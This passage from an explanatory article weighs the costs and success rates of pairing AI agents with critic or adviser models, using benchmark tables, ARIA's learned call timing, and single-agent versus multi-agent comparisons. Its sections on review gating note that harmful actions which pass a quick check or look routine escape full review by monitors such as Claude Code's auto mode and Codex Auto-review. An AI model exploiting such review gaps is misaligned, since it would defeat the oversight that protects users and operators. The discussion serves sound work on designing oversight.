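| Flash alone | 18.0% | $11.48 | 72.5% | $5.07 |
| Pro alone | 62.0% | $45.90 | 98.3% | $22.50 |
| One call at the start | 24.0% | $10.90 | 70.0% | $5.69 |
| Calls on request | 29.3% | $15.77 | 87.5% | $6.16 |
| Calls at every decision point, up to four | 34.0% | $21.39 | 87.5% | $9.01 |
| Learned timing, up to four calls | 48.0% | $22.09 | 93.3% | $7.77 |
| AutoMix | 52.0% | $59.68 | 97.5% | $24.98 |

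**A quick check can decide which steps get a full review.** Claude Code's auto mode works this way. In the 50-step example, suppose a quick check costs 0.05 units and flags one step in ten. The quick checks cost 2.5 units and the five full reviews cost 7.5, so the total is 10 units, compared with 75 for fully reviewing every step. However, a bad action that passes the quick check never gets a full review.

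The saving also depends on a cheap first stage. In AutoMix, the weaker model attempts the whole task and checks its own answer, and the system passes doubtful cases to the stronger model. On the coding tasks, this cost 30% more than giving every task to Pro, because the developer often paid for two attempts and a check.

Calling the critic only when the system requested it was one of the cheaper arrangements, but the system made only 0.41 requests per coding task, and 77% of them came in the last third of the run.

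Anthropic found that reminding Haiku 4.5 to consult its adviser early raised its success rate by about 7 points. The same reminder had no measurable effect on Sonnet and slightly lowered Opus's results. On tasks where the agent would normally have waited until at least its seventh turn to consult the adviser, a reminder before the second turn was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points, probably because the adviser had too little information.

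**If the critic is called only for risky actions,** software, not the agent, decides when to call it. Lehrburger recommends using a signal that is easy to check, such as a large payout or a certain range of fraud scores. Codex's Auto-review checks actions that would cross the sandbox boundary. At the review rate in OpenAI's snapshot (about 7% of actions), the agent in the 50-step example would need three or four reviews. But someone has to decide in advance what counts as risky, and a harmful action that looks routine gets no review.

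A developer can apply the same rule to whole pieces of work. *Reviewer-gates* (Hernandez, 2026) describes reviewing agents that block each code change until it meets written rules. A change takes 30 to 120 minutes this way. Hernandez skips the reviewers for small fixes and throwaway prototypes, and works on several features at once so that the wait matters less.

Sowietzki and colleagues' own method, ARIA, learns the timing from experience. During training, each run earns

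1 if the task succeeds, otherwise 0, minus a fixed price for each call

The controller then learns when a call tends to be worth its price, using simple signals such as how far the task has progressed and whether an error has appeared. On the coding tasks, it solved 48.0% with 2.8 calls per task, while a version that called at random times solved 28.0% with 2.5. Calling at every decision point, with the limit raised from four calls to ten, solved 54.7% but cost more, at about $28. On the customer-service tasks, the same increase raised the cost and lowered the success rate.

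The developer pays for a well-timed call to the critic even if the agent ignores the advice. In 58% of the coding tasks that ARIA failed, the main problem was that the agent had ignored relevant advice.

### The same budget without a critic

A fair test compares an adviser with other uses of the same budget, such as sending some whole tasks to the stronger model. To match ARIA's 48.0% on the coding tasks this way, a developer would have to give Pro about 68% of them, chosen at random, at a total cost of about $35. ARIA cost less, at $22. Its advantage was smaller on Terminal-Bench, where the tasks have less in common.

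Another option is to let a single agent think for longer. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared one agent with several multi-agent designs on questions that require linking several facts, giving each the same number of reasoning tokens. In one design, a debate, two copies of the model criticised each other. In another, an ensemble, a judge picked the best of several answers. The single agent was the best or statistically tied for best at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too little for useful reasoning. At 500 tokens, it averaged 39.0%, compared with 38.0% for the debate and about 31% for the ensemble.

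Tran and Kiela explain this with a result from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent has in its context, and M a message that another model writes from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The message can't reveal more about the answer than the context it came from. An agent that used its context perfectly would therefore gain nothing from the message.

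Real agents don't use long or cluttered contexts perfectly, so a second model can help by picking out what matters. The inequality also assumes that the message contains nothing from outside the context, so it doesn't apply to a critic that runs a test or looks up a policy page. The experiments used copies of one model without tools, so they are better evidence about self-criticism than about a strong model advising a weaker agent.

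Coordination also takes time. Kim and colleagues gave single agents and agent teams the same token budget. Centralised teams took 285% more turns than a single agent, and hybrid teams took 515% more. A hybrid team therefore had about a sixth as many tokens per turn as a single agent.

The most direct comparison between an adviser and extra effort comes from a financial research agent made by the company Samaya. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation*, trained a small model with 8 billion parameters to read each question and write advice before the agent starts. The results on 220 questions were:

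| Setup | Score | Cost per question | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 52.9% | $0.93 | 214 seconds |
| Agent alone, high effort | 56.0% | $1.81 | 278 seconds |
| Agent with trained adviser | 56.6% | $1.14 | 257 seconds |

The last two scores are too close to tell apart with 220 questions, so the adviser's advantage is mainly its lower price. It costs $0.67 less per question than the high-effort agent, which also has better tools. Compared with the ordinary agent, it costs $0.21 more and takes 43 seconds longer.

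These prices leave out the cost of training. To find out what advice would help, Koyluoglu ran the agent on 1,819 training questions with four strategies each. Each of the 7,276 runs took about four minutes and cost about a dollar, for a total of roughly $7,300 before training the adviser. The saving of $0.67 per question covers this after about 10,900 questions. A firm that asks 100 questions a day would need about three and a half months to break even. If it replaced the agent before then, it might have to collect new runs and train the adviser again.
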